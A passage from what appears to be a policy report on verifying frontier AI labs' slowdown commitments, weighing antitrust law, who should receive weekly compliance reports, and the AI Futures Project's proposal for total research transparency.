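Labs that sell in Europe would also have to comply with EU competition law, even if they had an American exemption. Mayer Brown's *Antitrust At Scale* (2026) notes, in discussing pricing algorithms, that European authorities can act against an exchange of information without proving a formal agreement. Companies that break the rules risk fines of up to 10% of worldwide turnover.

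The closest case to a weekly report between labs is the European Commission's 1992 ban on an exchange that let the main sellers of tractors in Britain see one another's recent sales in detail. The exchange included no prices, but the Commission thought it would weaken competition in a market with so few sellers. The Court of Justice upheld the decision in 1998. EU law allows some agreements that restrict competition if they improve products or promote technical progress and give consumers a fair share of the benefit. Labs could argue that safer AI meets this test, but they would also have to show that nothing less restrictive would work.

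### Who should see the report?

Who sees the report affects legal risk, trade secrets and security, and how much the report helps a rival decide whether to keep its own promise. These ratings assume the same weekly checks in every case.

| Audience | Legal risk of the exchange | Trade secrets | Security | Usefulness to rivals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Rivals only** | Highest | At risk from the companies best able to use them | Every lab that receives details must protect them | High, if they can examine the evidence |
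| **Intermediary that releases pass or fail** | Lower | Mostly safe if the intermediary is careful | One more place to attack | High, if they trust the intermediary |
| **Government** | Low if each lab reports separately | Fairly safe, depending on secrecy laws | A very attractive target | None unless the government releases an answer |
| **Public** | Lower than for rivals only | Lost if the report includes details | Attackers can read it too | High |

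Sending the reports to any of these audiences does not make the original promise legal. If two labs agree to delay their next models, sending the weekly reports through an intermediary reduces the legal risk from exchanging information, but not the risk from the agreement itself.

If only rival labs see the reports, the readers will have the expertise to notice a suspicious explanation and a strong reason to look for one. But their engineers could also use what they learn. To limit this, each lab could let only a few compliance staff see the reports and keep those staff away from decisions about products and prices. Companies planning a merger often use a similar arrangement, called a clean team. Small labs might struggle to spare the people.

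Recipients would also learn some news before investors did. Now that Anthropic's shares trade publicly, someone at a rival who read that Anthropic had delayed a training run could profit by selling the shares before the news came out. Insider-trading law would restrict this, but labs would need to track everyone who saw the reports.

Cotra writes that a private programme for sharing evidence between labs "has been tried and it's very difficult in practice". She does not describe the attempt, so it is hard to tell whether the main difficulty was law, distrust or the work involved. She was also writing about technical evidence detailed enough to help labs develop safety standards, and a weekly yes-or-no answer would be simpler. OpenAI and Anthropic ran a joint safety evaluation in 2025, but they tested only released models. Felstead suggests that fear of antitrust law may have been one reason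 for this limit.

**An intermediary.** An embedded evaluator could keep the compute figures, code and job logs confidential and tell rivals only whether each lab had met its commitments that week. With three commitments, a rival would receive 156 short answers a year about each lab and could not reconstruct a training method from them. The arrangement would also be easier to defend than the one in *American Column*, because the lumber producers' expert gave them details of one another's sales and advised them on how much to produce, and the evaluator would do neither.

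The main drawback is that rivals cannot check the evidence themselves. If the evaluator reports a breach and the accused lab disagrees, the other labs have to decide whom to believe. Releasing more evidence would help, but it would weaken the protection just when the labs are most suspicious of one another. The second inspection in the graded response would avoid this, because only another evaluator would see the disputed records.

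Each lab could report to **a government agency** without exchanging anything with its rivals. This largely avoids the legal problem of a private exchange, especially if a law requires the reports. If the law also set the limits, the labs would not have to agree on them. But rivals would see none of the information, as with the incident reports in California and New York, unless the law let the agency publish at least whether each lab passed or failed.

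Labs may also worry about what the government would do with the details. Officials could leak them, use them to favour one company or pass them to the armed forces. Hackers could steal them too. In a breach disclosed in 2015, hackers stole records on more than 20 million people from the US government's personnel office. A similar breach would do less damage if the government collected only the answers and left the raw logs at the labs.

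Publishing a report lets journalists, customers and independent researchers look for mistakes. It may also reduce the antitrust risk. In *Todd v. Exxon* (2001), a case about oil companies that shared salary data, a federal appeals court considered how recent and specific the data were and whether they were public. Courts treat the sharing of published data more leniently because customers and workers can use the data too. Publication is not a complete defence, because companies can also coordinate through public announcements.

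The greatest risk of publication is to security. Suppose a lab reports that one of its internal platforms has no working monitor. Rivals would want to know this right away, but so would anyone hoping to steal a model. The lab could publish "monitoring promise not met" immediately and name the platform only after repairing it. The delay should have a fixed limit, or the lab could cite an unfinished repair to withhold the name indefinitely.

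Giving different audiences different information seems better than relying on any one audience. The intermediary could collect the evidence and publish each pass or fail result to everyone at once, so that no rival or investor learns it first. The government could receive fuller details of serious incidents. Rival labs' security staff could receive technical warnings, as they already do for cyberattacks, without seeing how the affected lab divides its compute. Any joint slowdown would still need legal permission, but the reports would give antitrust authorities much less to object to.

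### Should the public see the research itself?

The AI Futures Project's AI 2040 plan would go much further. Under its proposed "total research transparency", the public could see almost all the code, algorithms, experiments and training runs of every frontier lab, almost as soon as the labs' own researchers could. The labs would keep only a few things secret, mainly model weights, some training data and customers' information. The plan assumes a deal in which the United States and China regulate AI together, so a few labs could not start it by themselves.

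Research would take place in special data centres, where outsiders could buy computing time and run their own experiments on the latest models. Limiting outgoing data to about one megabyte a second would make it hard to steal a model. At that speed, copying a two-terabyte model would take about 23 days, even if the thief used the whole connection. All outgoing data would also go into a public record, where others could notice the theft.

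The strongest argument for the plan is that it would make cheating much harder. A lab could study the methods of six evaluators in order to mislead them, but it could not predict what thousands of outside researchers, including its rivals' staff, would look for in the same records. Evaluators now often have to explain in advance why each piece of information they want to publish matters for safety, whereas with open research, someone could discover a danger nobody had thought to ask about.

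Making all research open would also weaken one reason to race. A lab might research models that reason in a form people cannot read, for fear that a rival is doing so in secret. With open research, it could see that nobody else was trying, and it would gain little by trying first because the others could copy its results. Smaller companies could catch up too, which would answer much of Gomez's complaint.

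But secret projects could also copy the results. The AI Futures Project roughly estimates that 67% of algorithmic progress would leak under total research transparency, 47% if researchers and auditors worked inside a guarded area and released only edited reports, and 14% if they could neither leave nor send information out. It admits lacking expertise in security. If the estimates are about right, releasing only edited reports would protect little, because researchers can remember a good idea and take it home.

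The plan accepts these leaks on the grounds that bad regulation is a greater danger than secret projects, and it would slow the discovery of new algorithms, leaving less to steal. The plan depends on governments finding most of the secret data centres, which would not appear in the public records. Openness could also make the race closer by helping weaker labs catch up, and in some of the models described earlier, a closer race leads labs to take more risks.

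Labs might respond by avoiding research that would embarrass them. As with incident counts, a lab that looked hard for problems would appear worse than one that hardly looked. The AI Futures Project calls this risk "safety theater". Mandatory tests would help, but they would not make researchers pursue an awkward result that no rule required them to investigate.

The leading labs would probably fight the plan, because it would destroy trade secrets on which much of their value depends. The government might also have to compensate them for disclosing secrets it had promised to protect. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court held that disclosing a pesticide maker's data could require compensation if the government had guaranteed confidentiality, but not if the company had submitted the data knowing the government might disclose them. A new law could therefore make openness a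 condition of future frontier research more easily than it could expose past work.

Labs could adopt a smaller version before such a law passes. They could publish the code for their monitors, the full results of their safety tests and detailed accounts of failures, while keeping their training methods secret. This would provide much of the evidence that Cotra wants and help other labs copy good safeguards. It would not show whether a lab was keeping a promise to slow down, so rivals would still need the weekly pass-or-fail result.
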